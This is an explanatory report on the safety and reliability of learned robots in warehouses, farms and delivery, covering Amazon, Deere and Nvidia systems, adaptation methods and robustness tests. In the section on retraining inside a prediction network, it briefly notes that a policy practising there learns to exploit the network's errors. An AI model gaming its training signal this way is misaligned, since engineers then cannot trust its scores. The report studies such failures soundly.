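# Safety and reliability of AI-driven robots in warehouses, farms and logistics

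## How learned robots work and what safety and reliability mean

Warehouses, farms and delivery companies have used automatic machines for decades. Most of these machines repeat a programmed motion in a space arranged around them. In recent years, their makers have begun to add machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to large numbers of examples instead of writing all the rules themselves. A robot with such software can pick up a parcel whose shape nobody described to it, or drive over ground that rain changed the night before, but its behavior is less predictable. In a 2026 report in Mint, John Keilman writes that the industry calls traditional industrial robots "deterministic", because they follow fixed rules and produce a constant result, and the new humanoid robots "probabilistic", because their software works with statistical likelihoods.

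A learned policy is a model trained on data that turns sensor readings into robot movements. Most robots now at work combine learned parts with conventional ones, and their safety often depends on what each part does.

### Four machines

Amazon's stowing arm puts goods onto storage shelves, which *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes as fabric bookcases ("pods") divided into bins. Elastic bands across each bin's opening keep items from falling out when a mobile robot carries the pod away. Workers stow items by hand more than 14 billion times a year, and one building can hold over a million different products. The engineers designed the arm to handle 80% of those products, stowing 300 items an hour for more than 20 hours a day.

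Amazon's Proteus is an autonomous mobile robot (AMR), a wheeled robot that finds its own way instead of following a fixed track. It slides under a cart, lifts it and carries it across the building. Proteus moves among the staff, unlike Amazon's older cart-like robots, which run in caged-off areas, according to Wessling in *How Amazon developed precision autonomy for Proteus AMR*.

John Deere's driverless 8R tractor weighs 40,000 pounds and can till a field with nobody in the cab. *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (Miller, 2023) describes six pairs of cameras that cover the full circle around the tractor, with each pair capturing distance as well as color.

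Delivery robots are the fourth kind. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, reports that wheeled ones carry restaurant meals at about 7 km/h in a handful of cities, while delivery drones fly above most obstacles.

### From camera to motor

The stowing arm's cycle begins with perception, and nearly all of this stage is learned. When a pod arrives, four pairs of stereo cameras photograph it. One neural network finds the bins in the picture in about 25 milliseconds. For each bin, a second network marks the elastic bands (5 ms), a third outlines the individual items behind them (50 ms), and a fourth estimates how far away everything is (80 ms). The system then uses ordinary geometry to turn these outputs into a flat, front-on map of the bin.

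The software then estimates how much room the arm could make by pushing the contents aside, compares up to 32 waiting items with up to 52 bins, and selects one of a small set of movements that engineers designed. The arm may slide the item straight in or first sweep the neighbors sideways with a thin metal plank. It follows a path from a table of about 300,000 trajectories that Amazon computed in advance, with small corrections on the spot. As the arm moves, the motion planner receives feedback 100 times a second, and the control loop beneath it sends new commands to the motors 500 times a second. After a sweep, the software uses force and position readings to determine the width of the gap. If the item won't fit, the arm keeps hold of it and sends it back to the queue.

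This arm's perception is learned but its movement is engineered, so strictly speaking it has no learned policy. *Vision-language-action models are the next leap in autonomous robotics* (Shinde, 2026) calls the general pattern a modular pipeline, in which perception, planning and control are separate systems joined by hand-tuned interfaces. An engineer can at least inspect the map between the stages and check whether it was wrong.

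A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. VLAs are large and therefore slow. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) reports timings for the company's own models, which output actions in "chunks" of 50, enough for one second of movement. Computing a chunk takes 97 ms, and image handling and the network bring the total delay to 108 ms on a fixed robot and 139 ms on a mobile one. Each action lasts 20 ms, so the robot goes through five to seven actions from the old chunk before the new one arrives.

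With its earlier models, the company let the robot finish a chunk of actions, pause, and start the next chunk from rest. The last movement in each chunk was based on an image more than a second old, so if a person had stepped in front of the arm during that time, the policy could not have responded. The company's newer method computes the next chunk while the arm is still moving. It holds fixed the first few actions, which the arm will have carried out by the time the new chunk is ready, and fills in the rest so that the two chunks join smoothly.

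That is one reason to put conventional software between a policy and the motors. PickNik's *Connect a VLA Policy to the ExecutePolicy Behavior*, the manual for a commercial robot-control package, describes a component that checks every point of a chunk against the robot's joint limits and a stored model of the surroundings before passing the chunk on. The check depends on the accuracy of that model, so it can't account for a person the sensors have missed.

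A safety function is a part of the machine meant to prevent harm, for example by stopping when a person is near. Functional safety is the engineering discipline of making such parts work dependably even when components fail. On Proteus the safety function is a "safety bubble", a protective boundary around the robot. When someone approaches, the robot can change its route. Texas Instruments' *Amazon Robotics and TI* (2024), a promotional account from a supplier, adds that the processors contain a separate section that checks the hardware's health and can trigger a shutdown. Proteus holds a SIL 2 certificate. SIL, or safety integrity level, is a graded scale of how dependable a safety function has to be. Keilman quotes Amit Goel of the chip company Nvidia, who describes a "safety brain" beside a "functional brain".

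On the first driverless Deere tractors, a learned model helps decide when to brake. A neural network labels every pixel of an image in about 100 ms, and if something is in the way, the vision computer requests a stop, which the tractor then carries out. Mobility Engineering Technology's *CES 2025* reports that the second-generation kit can see out to about 25 meters and drive at up to 19 km/h, or 5.3 meters a second. If its network takes about as long as the old one, a tractor at top speed travels about half a meter while the computer processes an image, and it has just under five seconds to stop after an object comes into range. That is ample time to brake, but the computer won't request a stop if the network fails to recognize the obstacle.

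### How the learned parts learn

In imitation learning, a model learns a task from human demonstrations. A person steers the robot by remote control through the same job hundreds of times, and engineers train the model on the recordings, as an interviewee explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A known weakness of this method is that errors compound. A small error puts the robot in a position that never came up in the demonstrations, where its next prediction is likely to be worse.

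In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error instead of from a demonstrator. It tries actions, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. This would wear out a lot of real hardware, so most of the practice happens in simulation. Chip.pl's *Amazon ma już milion robotów* (2026) notes that a simulated robot can drop an object a million times while thousands of copies practice in parallel. It also describes a drawback, which is that real conditions differ from simulated ones. The real floor has slightly different friction, the motor responds a little later, light comes from a direction nobody modeled, and the object is more slippery.

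VLAs mostly start from models already trained on internet data. This approach dates from July 2023, when Google trained a multimodal language model to output robot actions and called it RT-2. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes the test that persuaded the field. Researchers laid out photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. It did, though she wasn't in its robot data, because the model had learned her name from the web and had only needed robot demonstrations to learn the arm movement.

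Robots with this general knowledge still need local practice. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how companies adapt its models by collecting demonstrations, training, testing on the robot, and using the failures to decide what data to collect next. The company's partners include agricultural and heavy-machinery firms. Most of the applications shown in the paper ran on remote servers, and some had trouble with their network connection. The tractor avoids this kind of failure by carrying its vision computer on board.

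Less of this has reached the working floor than the demonstrations suggest. Amazon's Robin arms lift packages out of jumbled piles. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour, Jamieson and colleagues, 2023) describes a small learned model that ranks the arms' possible picks by their chance of success. A separate step then checks the best ones for collisions. Proteus docks with a cart in two programmed steps, following a shallow S-curve to line up and then driving straight underneath. It uses printed floor markers to correct its position to the millimeter. Rivière and Denain concluded in February 2026 that most of the tasks robots do commercially are simple ones where purpose-built systems already work well.

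Amazon says its FAR-1 model now runs on about 500 of its production robots, and the company plans ten times as many during 2027, according to Infobae's *Amazon presentó FAR-1, una IA para robots* (2026). Amazon also says the model has 62 billion parameters and answers questions about a new image in under 200 ms. It has not said what the 500 robots do. They make up about one in two thousand of its robots, based on the fleet of over a million it had in July 2025.

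### Training data and operating conditions

The training distribution is the range of situations represented in the data a model learned from. Distribution shift is any difference between those situations and the ones the robot meets in use. An out-of-distribution input is a sensor reading or situation unlike those in the training data. The simulated floor with the wrong friction is an example of distribution shift, and so is a field after the first snow if all the training pictures came from summer.

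It is hard to tell from outside where a training distribution ends. Agia (2026) writes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation, that vision-language-action models (VLAs) remain highly sensitive to changes in an object's shape or position, the lighting, and even the phrasing of the instruction. He adds that a situation can lie inside the training distribution but in a sparse part of it, where the model has too few examples to be dependable. However, many inputs that look unfamiliar cause no trouble.

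A robot's own choices can limit the variety of its training data. Amazon's stowing software used to put the largest item into the smallest space that would take it, so nearly all its records came from tight fits, and a model trained on them would have learned little about other placements. Hudson and colleagues therefore let the system loosen its margins or choose a movement at random up to 5% of the time, accepting some worse attempts in exchange for more varied data. They also have to keep collecting data, because each time the engineers improve a movement, the old records no longer match how the robot moves.

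A robot's operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain, are the stated limits of place, speed, light, weather and people present within which it is approved to work. People write these limits down, whereas the training distribution is whatever the data happened to contain. Nothing guarantees that the two match, so a robot can be working well within its stated limits in conditions very unlike those in its training data.

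One way to bring them together is to narrow the conditions in which the robot works. The stowing cell has bright LED panels, and a worker removes liquids and damaged goods before the items reach the arm. Engineers have far fewer such options outdoors.

| Setting | People nearby | What changes from hour to hour or week to week |
|---|---|---|
| Closed robot cell (stowing arm) | None in the working zone | Items, and how they lie in the bin |
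| Shared warehouse floor (Proteus) | Workers on foot | People, carts and other robots in the way |
| Street or low airspace (delivery robot, drone) | The public | Pedestrians, traffic, light, weather |
| Orchard (spraying tractor) | Few | Branches, canopy, satellite signal, crop growth |
| Open field (tillage tractor) | Few, but nobody controls who walks in | Dust, rain, light, soil, crop growth, animals |

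*The rise of the autonomous farm*, a TechRadar article by a John Deere technology lead, calls the farm a smart factory without a roof. A single item in the table can change how a machine is built. In orchards, dense canopy makes satellite positioning less accurate, so Deere's orchard tractor carries lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and works out its path between the trees as it goes.

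Jobs further down the table are not always harder. Rivière and Denain point out that driving tolerates larger errors than handling, since a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. An open field is unpredictable but mostly empty, and stopping there is nearly always acceptable. An arm in a cell has to make precise contact with hundreds of unfamiliar objects an hour, but a barrier separates it from people. Amazon's Vulcan arm, which picks from and stows into pods of this kind, works in a zone without people. Agility's humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory.

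### Safety and reliability

Safety means that the robot does no harm. Reliability means that the job gets done. A parked tractor is perfectly safe.

Safety and reliability conflicted when Deere's tractors kept stopping for birds. Deere had not expected so many, and the birds were slow to leave. The tractors were designed to stop for anything they couldn't identify. Willy Pell of Blue River Technology, Deere's subsidiary, quoted by BigDATAwire (2022), gave the example of a billboard that has blown down in a field. No one has enough pictures of fallen billboards to train a network on them. Stopping is a sensible default, but it works only when the network registers an object as unfamiliar, so the tractor won't stop for a strange object that the network labels as soil.

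To keep birds from stopping the tractor, Deere created a new image class, "floaters", and set the tractor to keep going when it detects one. That restored the output, but the tractor also no longer stops for anything else the network wrongly puts in that class. Deere also bought a company, SparkAI, whose staff look at the pictures from a stopped tractor and restart it within seconds if the alarm was false. This keeps the cautious default in place, but somebody has to be available to judge the pictures.

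In the stowing arm the trade between caution and output is an explicit sum. In the version with a learned risk model, the software estimates for each possible action the hourly rate that would result:

$$\text{expected rate} = p\,\frac{N+1}{T+t_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{N}{T+t_0}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated chance that the attempt succeeds, $N$ the number of items stowed so far, $T$ the time spent so far, and $t_1$ and $t_0$ the time a successful or a failed attempt would take. When full pods have kept $N$ low, the formula favors riskier attempts. It has no separate term for damage, so a failed attempt that drops the item on the floor differs from one that leaves it safely in the gripper only in the time it takes. Separate safety constraints rule out some actions beforehand, such as putting heavy items on high shelves.

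Stopping isn't always safe. Delivery robots occasionally get stuck in the middle of the road. Some humanoids weigh close to 200 pounds, and one that loses power can fall on someone beside it. Poor reliability can also create danger because workers have to approach the machine to clear jams.

Reliability percentages are easier to interpret when converted into time between failures. From interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain put the reliability of warehouse picking at over 99%, possibly 99.9%. At 300 picks an hour, 99% means a failure every twenty minutes, while 99.9% means one about every three hours and twenty minutes. Operators track this interval as the mean time between failures or assists, which is operating time divided by the number of failures and interventions. An intervention is any occasion on which a person has to help, correct or restart the robot. If one attendant looks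 after twenty such arms and every failure needs a visit, 99% reliability means a call every minute, which no one could keep up with, while 99.9% means one every ten minutes.

Tasks with several steps are even harder to complete reliably. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds only about 90% of the time. Rivière and Denain also warn that many demonstrations seem to depend on controlled set-ups and heavy resetting between attempts, which aren't available during a working shift.

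A success rate also depends on what counts as failure. Hudson and colleagues separate "unproductive" cycles, in which the arm fails to place the item but keeps hold of it and can try again, from defects such as drops and damage. In their warehouse tally, unproductive cycles outnumbered defects by about two to one. Defects are more serious because a crushed box costs money, while an unproductive cycle only wastes some seconds. Neither count measures how often the machine came close to hurting someone.

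## Experiments on how controllers adapt to changing conditions

A controller can adapt to a change in load, floor or task on two time scales. Within about a second, it can change how the robot moves in response to new sensor readings, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Over minutes, hours or days, engineers can collect new data and retrain the controller, which changes the weights. After retraining, earlier test results may not apply, because the robot is running a different model from the one engineers tested.

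Many of the clearest experiments use walking robots, because a walking robot falls over when its controller misjudges a load or a floor. Wheeled robots and arms must also handle unknown loads and slippery surfaces, but their failures are less obvious.

### Training on randomized simulations

The most common way to prepare a controller for changing conditions is domain randomization, which trains it in simulation before deployment. For each practice run, the simulator randomly picks values for properties such as friction, payload and motor strength from ranges that engineers choose. The controller's score depends on its results across all the runs, so training favors movements that work throughout those ranges. If the ranges are wide enough to cover real conditions, the controller should also work on the real robot.

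Nvidia's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes how Agility Robotics prepares its Digit humanoid in simulation. Engineers vary aisle widths, floor friction, lighting and the strength of shoves. They then run the same policy in a second simulator that calculates contact forces differently, which exposes movements that only work because of a quirk in the first. Digit robots now move totes in a Georgia warehouse run by GXO Logistics. Nvidia sells the simulator and gives no success rates, so its account is evidence that companies use the method but little evidence of how well it works.

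Choosing how wide the ranges should be is hard. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, compared narrow and wide ranges on a 19 kg two-legged robot. They trained the narrow policy with payloads of up to 3 kg and friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.2, and the wide policy with payloads of up to 20 kg and friction between 0.05 (about as slippery as ice) and 1.5. In a separate simulator, they loaded the robot with 15 kg or lowered the friction to 0.25. The narrow policy completed 3% of its ten-second test segments with the load and 54% on the slippery floor.

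The wide policy scored 0% in both tests, even though its training covered both conditions. The robot crouched and walked on its knees, which kept it stable, but the task required upright walking. The score therefore partly reflects how the task defined success. Still, the result shows the drawback of using one way of moving for every condition. The policy had no measurement of the load or the friction, so it needed a gait that would work with no load and with 20 kg, on ice and on rubber.

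### Inferring load and friction from recent movement

A controller that could identify its current conditions wouldn't need to compromise between them. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) supplied that information without extra sensors. Much of the later work builds on their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, which they trained entirely in simulation for a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg.

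A simulator has the true conditions on file. Kumar and colleagues described them with 17 numbers, $e_t$, which cover the payload and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder network $\mu$ compresses these to eight numbers, $z_t$. The policy $\pi$ combines the eight numbers with the robot's current state $x_t$ and its previous action $a_{t-1}$ to choose the next action:

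$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t,\, a_{t-1},\, z_t)$$

The encoder and the policy are trained together, so the eight numbers come to encode the information the policy needs to choose a movement. Two causes that require the same response can therefore produce the same numbers.

Outside the simulator nobody can supply $e_t$. However, when the policy commands a joint to move, a heavy load or a slippery floor makes the real movement differ from the command. The researchers therefore trained another network, $\phi$, to estimate the eight numbers from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

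$$\hat{z}_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1})$$

The training data for $\phi$ came from walks in which the policy had to rely on $\phi$'s imperfect estimates, so it included stumbles as well as smooth walking. On the real robot, $\phi$ updates its estimate 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second, while all weights stay fixed.

In simulation, the method succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained with domain randomization alone and 76.2% for a policy that received the true conditions. The half second of history therefore replaced most of the missing information. Without the estimates, the success rate dropped to 52.1%.

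Kumar and colleagues also poured oil on a plastic sheet, wrapped the real robot's feet in plastic and made it walk across. It succeeded in 90% of the runs. In the run they plotted, the robot began to slip after about two seconds, and the estimates then shifted and stayed shifted while the floor remained slippery. The robot had to slip before it could adapt. Any method that infers friction from movement has this limit, because a foot or wheel that keeps its grip moves much the same way on a slippery floor as on one with good friction. A delivery robot at 7 km/h travels almost a meter in half a second, which may be too far if a pedestrian is in front of it.

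The method also depends on the kinds of variation in its training, but it can handle some conditions outside the training ranges. The robot carried 12 kg with a high success rate, twice the heaviest load in training. It got down a flight of stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although the simulator had contained no stairs. A missed step probably produces joint readings like those from rough ground, which training did include. So the controller can cope with an unfamiliar condition if its effect on the robot is familiar. It failed when the effect was larger or of another kind, such as when the robot dropped suddenly on the stairs or rocks blocked several legs at once. The robot had no camera to detect these hazards in advance.

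A jammed leg is a different kind of change. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, extended the approach to faults of this sort in the robot's own body. Their network estimates the range of movement left in each joint and the extra mass on the trunk, from 0.4 seconds of history, and passes these estimates to a policy whose weights stay frozen. They gave a 15.7 kg robot ten real trials in each of four conditions, walking straight ahead on flat ground:

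| Change to the robot | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One front leg restricted to 30% of its range | 20% | 80% |
| One front leg restricted to 10% of its range | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

When one front leg was restricted to 30%, the robot used it as a crutch, keeping it on the ground while the other front leg swung forward. The gains are large, and ten trials are enough to show that the method helps. But all four conditions were within the training ranges, which included up to 7 kg of extra mass, and the robot still failed half the time with 5 kg.

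Kumar and colleagues had concluded that estimating physical quantities directly was difficult and unnecessary. In their simulations, a version that tried to recover all 17 numbers reached only 56.5%. Li and colleagues got good results from direct estimates, perhaps because they estimated fewer kinds of quantity and chose ones that strongly affect how the robot moves. Engineers can also read the output of their version, which is a practical advantage. Ordinary software could act on an estimated load of 6 kg on a robot rated for 5 kg, whereas eight compressed numbers have no units.

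*LocoFormer* (2025) does without a separate estimate. It is a single policy that uses a much longer history to control a variety of legged and wheeled robots. The drawback is speed, since such policies typically need several seconds of history, according to Li and colleagues. In their simulations, a policy built on this principle generally did worse than their own policy.

Controllers can also adapt to changes in how an object slides as the robot moves it. *Adaptive-MHE* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that pushed a box from smooth concrete onto a turf mat. One controller used an average friction value that the researchers had estimated beforehand. With it, the robot pushed too weakly on the turf, and the box stalled short of the goal. The other controller kept re-estimating the friction during the push and made the robot push harder on the turf. A stalled box is harmless, but pushing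 at turf strength on smooth concrete could send the box into somebody.

### Steering on wet grass

A farm vehicle on wet ground or a side slope doesn't travel in exactly the direction its wheels point. Engineers call the angle between the two directions the sideslip angle. At 2 meters a second, a sideslip angle of three degrees moves the vehicle about 10 cm sideways every second unless the steering compensates.

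*A Predictive Control Strategy to Offset-Point Tracking for Agricultural Mobile Robots* (2026) reports a field test on grass shortly after light rain, when the wheels were slipping. The controller is designed to keep the tool on the planned path, even when the tool sits well to one side of the robot. It compares the robot's position with the path, estimates the sideslip angles from the error, and uses them to calculate a new steering angle. It uses equations that engineers wrote rather than a learned model.

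The largest errors occurred where the path's curvature changed. With the tool at the front, the error peaked at 31 cm on the left side and 36 cm on the right as the robot moved from one arc to another. With the tool at the rear, it reached 27 cm on the left and 20 cm on the right where a straight line met an arc. Maize rows are typically about 75 cm apart, so an error of 36 cm would put a hoe meant to run midway between two rows almost on top of the plants.

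These figures compare tool positions with the slip estimate always in use, so they can't show how much error the estimate removed. Part of the remaining error is unrelated to wet grass and arises where the path's curvature jumps, because no steering movement can keep an offset tool exactly on the path there. The remedy is a smoother path, since better slip estimation wouldn't change this part of the error.

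### Correcting a motion by force

An arm touching an object can adapt faster than any of these methods, because contact forces show at once that something is wrong. The usual technique is impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring. If the arm should be at $x_d$ but is at $x$, it pushes towards its target with a force of roughly

$$F = k\,(x_d - x)$$

where $k$ is the stiffness. A high stiffness holds the arm accurately in place but makes it hard to push away, which is a problem if the thing pushing is a person's shoulder. A low stiffness lets the arm give way, but then an unexpectedly heavy item drags it down.

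*Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (2026) tested a robot arm that held loads of unknown weight while a person repeatedly pushed it. The software separated the load's force from the person's and adjusted the arm's stiffness and gravity compensation in real time. The researchers compared this adaptive control with two fixed stiffness settings, a stiff one of 2.4 and a soft one of 1.0. The stiff arm tracked its target fairly well but didn't yield to the person. The soft arm yielded, but then recovered slowly and drifted under the load. The adaptive arm yielded during contact and then returned to its target with a smaller error than either. Its safety depends on telling the two forces apart, because if the software mistook a person's push for extra weight, the arm could push back harder.

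A robot without a force sensor can also use contact to guide its actions. In *Ctrl-F* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy outputs a force to apply, and the researchers changed the object's mass partway through the task. The policy received neither the mass nor any force measurement, but it did receive the object's state, so it could raise the commanded force when the object began to drift from its intended path.

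How much extra force a heavier load needs depends on the task. A hanging load needs 9.81 newtons (N) for each added kilogram. For loads on a rope, the policy's command rose by 4.7 to 9.2 N per kilogram, but the force that reached the object rose by 9.4 to 10.6 N per kilogram because a rope carries whatever weight it holds. For boxes pushed or dragged along the floor, the command rose by 2 to 4 N per kilogram, which is about what friction requires. When the robot held a box between its palms, the command rose by 18.2 N per kilogram, mostly because the robot squeezed harder to stop the box from slipping. The same response might crush the contents of a soft carton.

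A policy trained only with constant masses adapted just as well. Unlike inferring conditions from a movement history, this kind of feedback doesn't depend much on whether training included the event that caused the error. But it can correct only errors that show up in the policy's inputs. If another box hides the object from the camera, the policy may not detect the drift.

### Retraining on minutes of new data

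When a change is too large for a fixed model, or is permanent, such as a worn gearbox, recalibrating one part of the software may be enough. *NeuralActuator* (2026) describes a neural network that models how a robot's motors respond to commands. To adapt it to changed hardware, the researchers recorded 12 new movements and continued training for 356 seconds. This reduced the error in predicted positions but left the error in predicted forces about the same.

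Dai and colleagues retrained a whole walking policy for the 15 kg load and for an oiled floor. They collected about 30 minutes of data in each condition by running 20 versions of the policy on the real robot, including unfinished ones from earlier in training. They used these recordings to adjust a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and actions. They then trained the policy further, using this network as a simulator, and put the improved policy back on the robot.

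Dai and colleagues used the 20 versions because a prediction network trained only on data from one good walker has no examples of what happens when the robot moves differently. In one test, such a network predicted steady walking for a policy that collapsed at once in the reference simulator. A policy that practices in such a network learns to exploit the network's errors. They therefore had several parts of the network make separate predictions, and subtracted points from the policy's score wherever these disagreed. They also limited each predicted walk to two seconds. When they extended it to 20 seconds, small errors accumulated and success on the slippery floor fell from 93.6% to 12.6%.

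They compared the result with other methods in simulation. One was system identification, in which engineers estimate the physical quantities from the same recordings, enter them into an ordinary simulator and train the policy there.

| Method | Success with 15 kg load | Success on slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation, trained on the wide ranges | 70% | 95% |
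| System identification | 96% | 0% |
| Retraining inside the prediction network | 97% | 99% |

System identification worked for the heavy load but failed completely on the slippery floor. It estimated the floor's friction at 0.89 instead of 0.25, so the policy was prepared for a floor with much more grip. On the slippery floor, Rapid Motor Adaptation did nearly as well as retraining and needed no new data. It did worse with the heavy load, where its results varied widely between training runs.

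On the real robot, the original policy failed every trial. After retraining, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on oil. Five trials are few, since a robot that succeeds only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in twenty. The method also requires running the robot for half an hour in conditions it can't yet handle, partly with unfinished policies. That may be acceptable in a laboratory with a padded floor, but it would be difficult in a working aisle. Kumar and colleagues had avoided collecting such data because they expected the falls to damage the robot.

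### Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations

A new task usually requires new demonstrations. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on these demonstrations, and a few may be enough because the model already has general skills.

Nvidia presented a model called GR00T 2 in November 2026. According to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), a Russian news report, the model takes in the latest camera images, an instruction and the robot's state, then predicts the coming images together with the movements that would produce them. About 92% of its 436,000 hours of training data is video that people recorded with head-mounted cameras while they worked. This footage contains no robot commands, but it shows how objects move when someone handles them.

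Nvidia tested the model on 50 tasks that the robot had not practiced. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports an average success rate of 40% with no demonstrations, 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. Without demonstrations, the robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. Five demonstrations came to less than three minutes of robot data, and the fine-tuning took about 30 minutes on a single gaming graphics card.

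The choice of tasks makes these figures higher than they would be for new work in general. Nvidia picked the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already passed 80% after five demonstrations, so a high average at that point was almost certain. If half of all the candidate tasks had failed to reach 80%, the 95% would describe only the better half. To estimate the chances of success on a new packing job, a warehouse manager would need to know how many tasks Nvidia left out. The selection probably raised the 40% and 71% too, since tasks that are easy to learn from five demonstrations are likely to be easier from the start.

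The rise from 40% to 95% on the same tasks still shows that, for tasks within the model's abilities, a few minutes of data can replace the hundreds of demonstrations earlier methods needed. But at the stowing arm's target of 300 items an hour, a 95% success rate would mean a failure every four minutes.

Infobae also lists weaknesses that the researchers acknowledge. The model takes no direct input from touch sensors, and it sometimes misses small errors such as a half-turned screw. A humanoid that had to wipe up a spill with a towel under its foot succeeded in less than half of its attempts. More demonstrations may not solve these problems if the cameras don't capture the information the task requires.

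### Reinforcement learning on the physical robot

A model that copies human demonstrations also has no direct way to become faster or more reliable than the demonstrators. Physical Intelligence therefore let one of its VLAs practice on real robots (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π*0.6*).

The robot first attempts the task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control to correct mistakes. Each time step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large penalty at the end. The researchers then train a second network, the value function $V$, to predict the score that the robot will collect from a given moment onwards. This amounts to predicting how many steps remain until success. The advantage of an action compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the network had predicted:

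$$A = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $r$ is the score for each step and $o$ is what the robot observes. Suppose the network predicts 100 remaining steps, and 10 steps later it predicts 80. The robot has used 10 steps and is 20 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is +10. If the robot had instead dropped the object and the prediction had risen to 150, the advantage would be −60.

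The researchers label each action as good or bad according to whether its advantage passes a threshold, but label all the expert's corrections as good. They then train the VLA on all the data with these labels as an extra input, so it also learns from failures as examples of bad actions. During deployment, the robot runs with the label set to "good".

Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso with a commercial machine. For espresso and the more varied laundry, successful completions per hour more than doubled, and the failure rate fell by about half or more. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another assembled boxes that a factory used for its packaging. The long runs are better evidence of reliability than a short demonstration because they allow more time for unusual situations to come up.

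The scoring rewards speed and completion. Spilled coffee counts as a failure in the espresso task, but the formula has no term for pressing too hard or moving close to someone's hand. Training will favor a faster movement even if it is riskier, as long as it doesn't cause a labeled failure. The limits on force and speed therefore have to come from outside the policy.

The method is also slower than its name may suggest, because the weights don't change while the robot works. Engineers collect a batch of attempts, retrain the model, and put the new version on the robot, repeating the cycle if necessary. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out one advantage of this, that engineers can test each new version before the robot uses it.

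That test needs to include the old tasks, because all of a model's skills share the same weights and an adjustment that improves one skill can damage another. Data that covers only the new task won't reveal the damage. Dai and colleagues, for example, tested their retrained walking policies only in the conditions for which they had retrained them, so their trials don't show how well the robot walks after the 15 kg load is removed from its back.

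Amin and colleagues started each round of training from the original pretrained model, using all the data collected for the task so far, and found that this helped to avoid gradual drift over several rounds. However, this method produces a separate model for each task, and they trained again from scratch to get a single model that could do every task. A company whose robots fold boxes in the morning and pack them in the afternoon would have to choose between switching models at noon and retraining a single model from scratch whenever either job changes.

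## Tests of robots outside their training conditions

Most controllers in the experiments above faced loads, floors and tasks that their training had roughly covered. To find the limits of that training, other researchers take a working policy, change something in its surroundings, and measure how far its success rate falls. In its survey, Epoch AI advises against assuming that a robot can transfer its skills to a new setting unless someone has shown that it can, because most demonstrations use robots fine-tuned for one task in one place.

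### Changes in light, camera and layout

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten publicly available VLAs in simulation. It began with LIBERO, an existing collection of tabletop tasks, on which eight of the ten models succeeded at least 85% of the time. It then varied seven conditions one at a time. The table gives success rates for five of the models under four of these changes.

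| Model | Unchanged | Light | Camera position | Object layout | Arm's starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 31.6% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 59.7% | 77.1% | 37.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 16.8% | 72.3% | 43.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 15.8% | 70.4% | 6.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 4.3% | 34.3% | 50.3% |

Scores on the unchanged tasks poorly predicted scores on the changed ones. π0 and UniVLA scored within a point of each other on the unchanged tasks, but a new layout lowered UniVLA's score by 61 points and π0's by only 24.

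New lighting alters the colors and shadows in an image without moving anything, so a policy can still work if it relies more on shapes than on particular pixel values. Fei and colleagues attribute much of the better models' success to the robot's wrist camera, which films the object up close, where the picture changes less. When they blacked out the other camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. With both cameras blacked out, success rates fell almost to zero.

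Moving the camera harms performance more. During training, each spot in the picture always matched the same spot on the table, so a policy could learn to convert one directly into the other. If somebody knocks the camera by five degrees, an object a meter away appears to move about 9 cm, and the arm reaches for the wrong place. Warehouses therefore have good reason to retest a robot after a technician cleans or replaces its camera.

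Newer models do much better on average than the best of the ten, OpenVLA-OFT, which averaged about 73% over the seven conditions. In June 2026, ACE Robotics (2026) announced an overall score of 89.0 for its Kairos model and listed 85.7 for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Kairos scored 97.7 for light, 96.8 for image noise and 95.8 for background. If all seven conditions count equally, it averaged about 83 on the other four, so most of its remaining failures came from changes in the camera, the robot, the wording and the layout.

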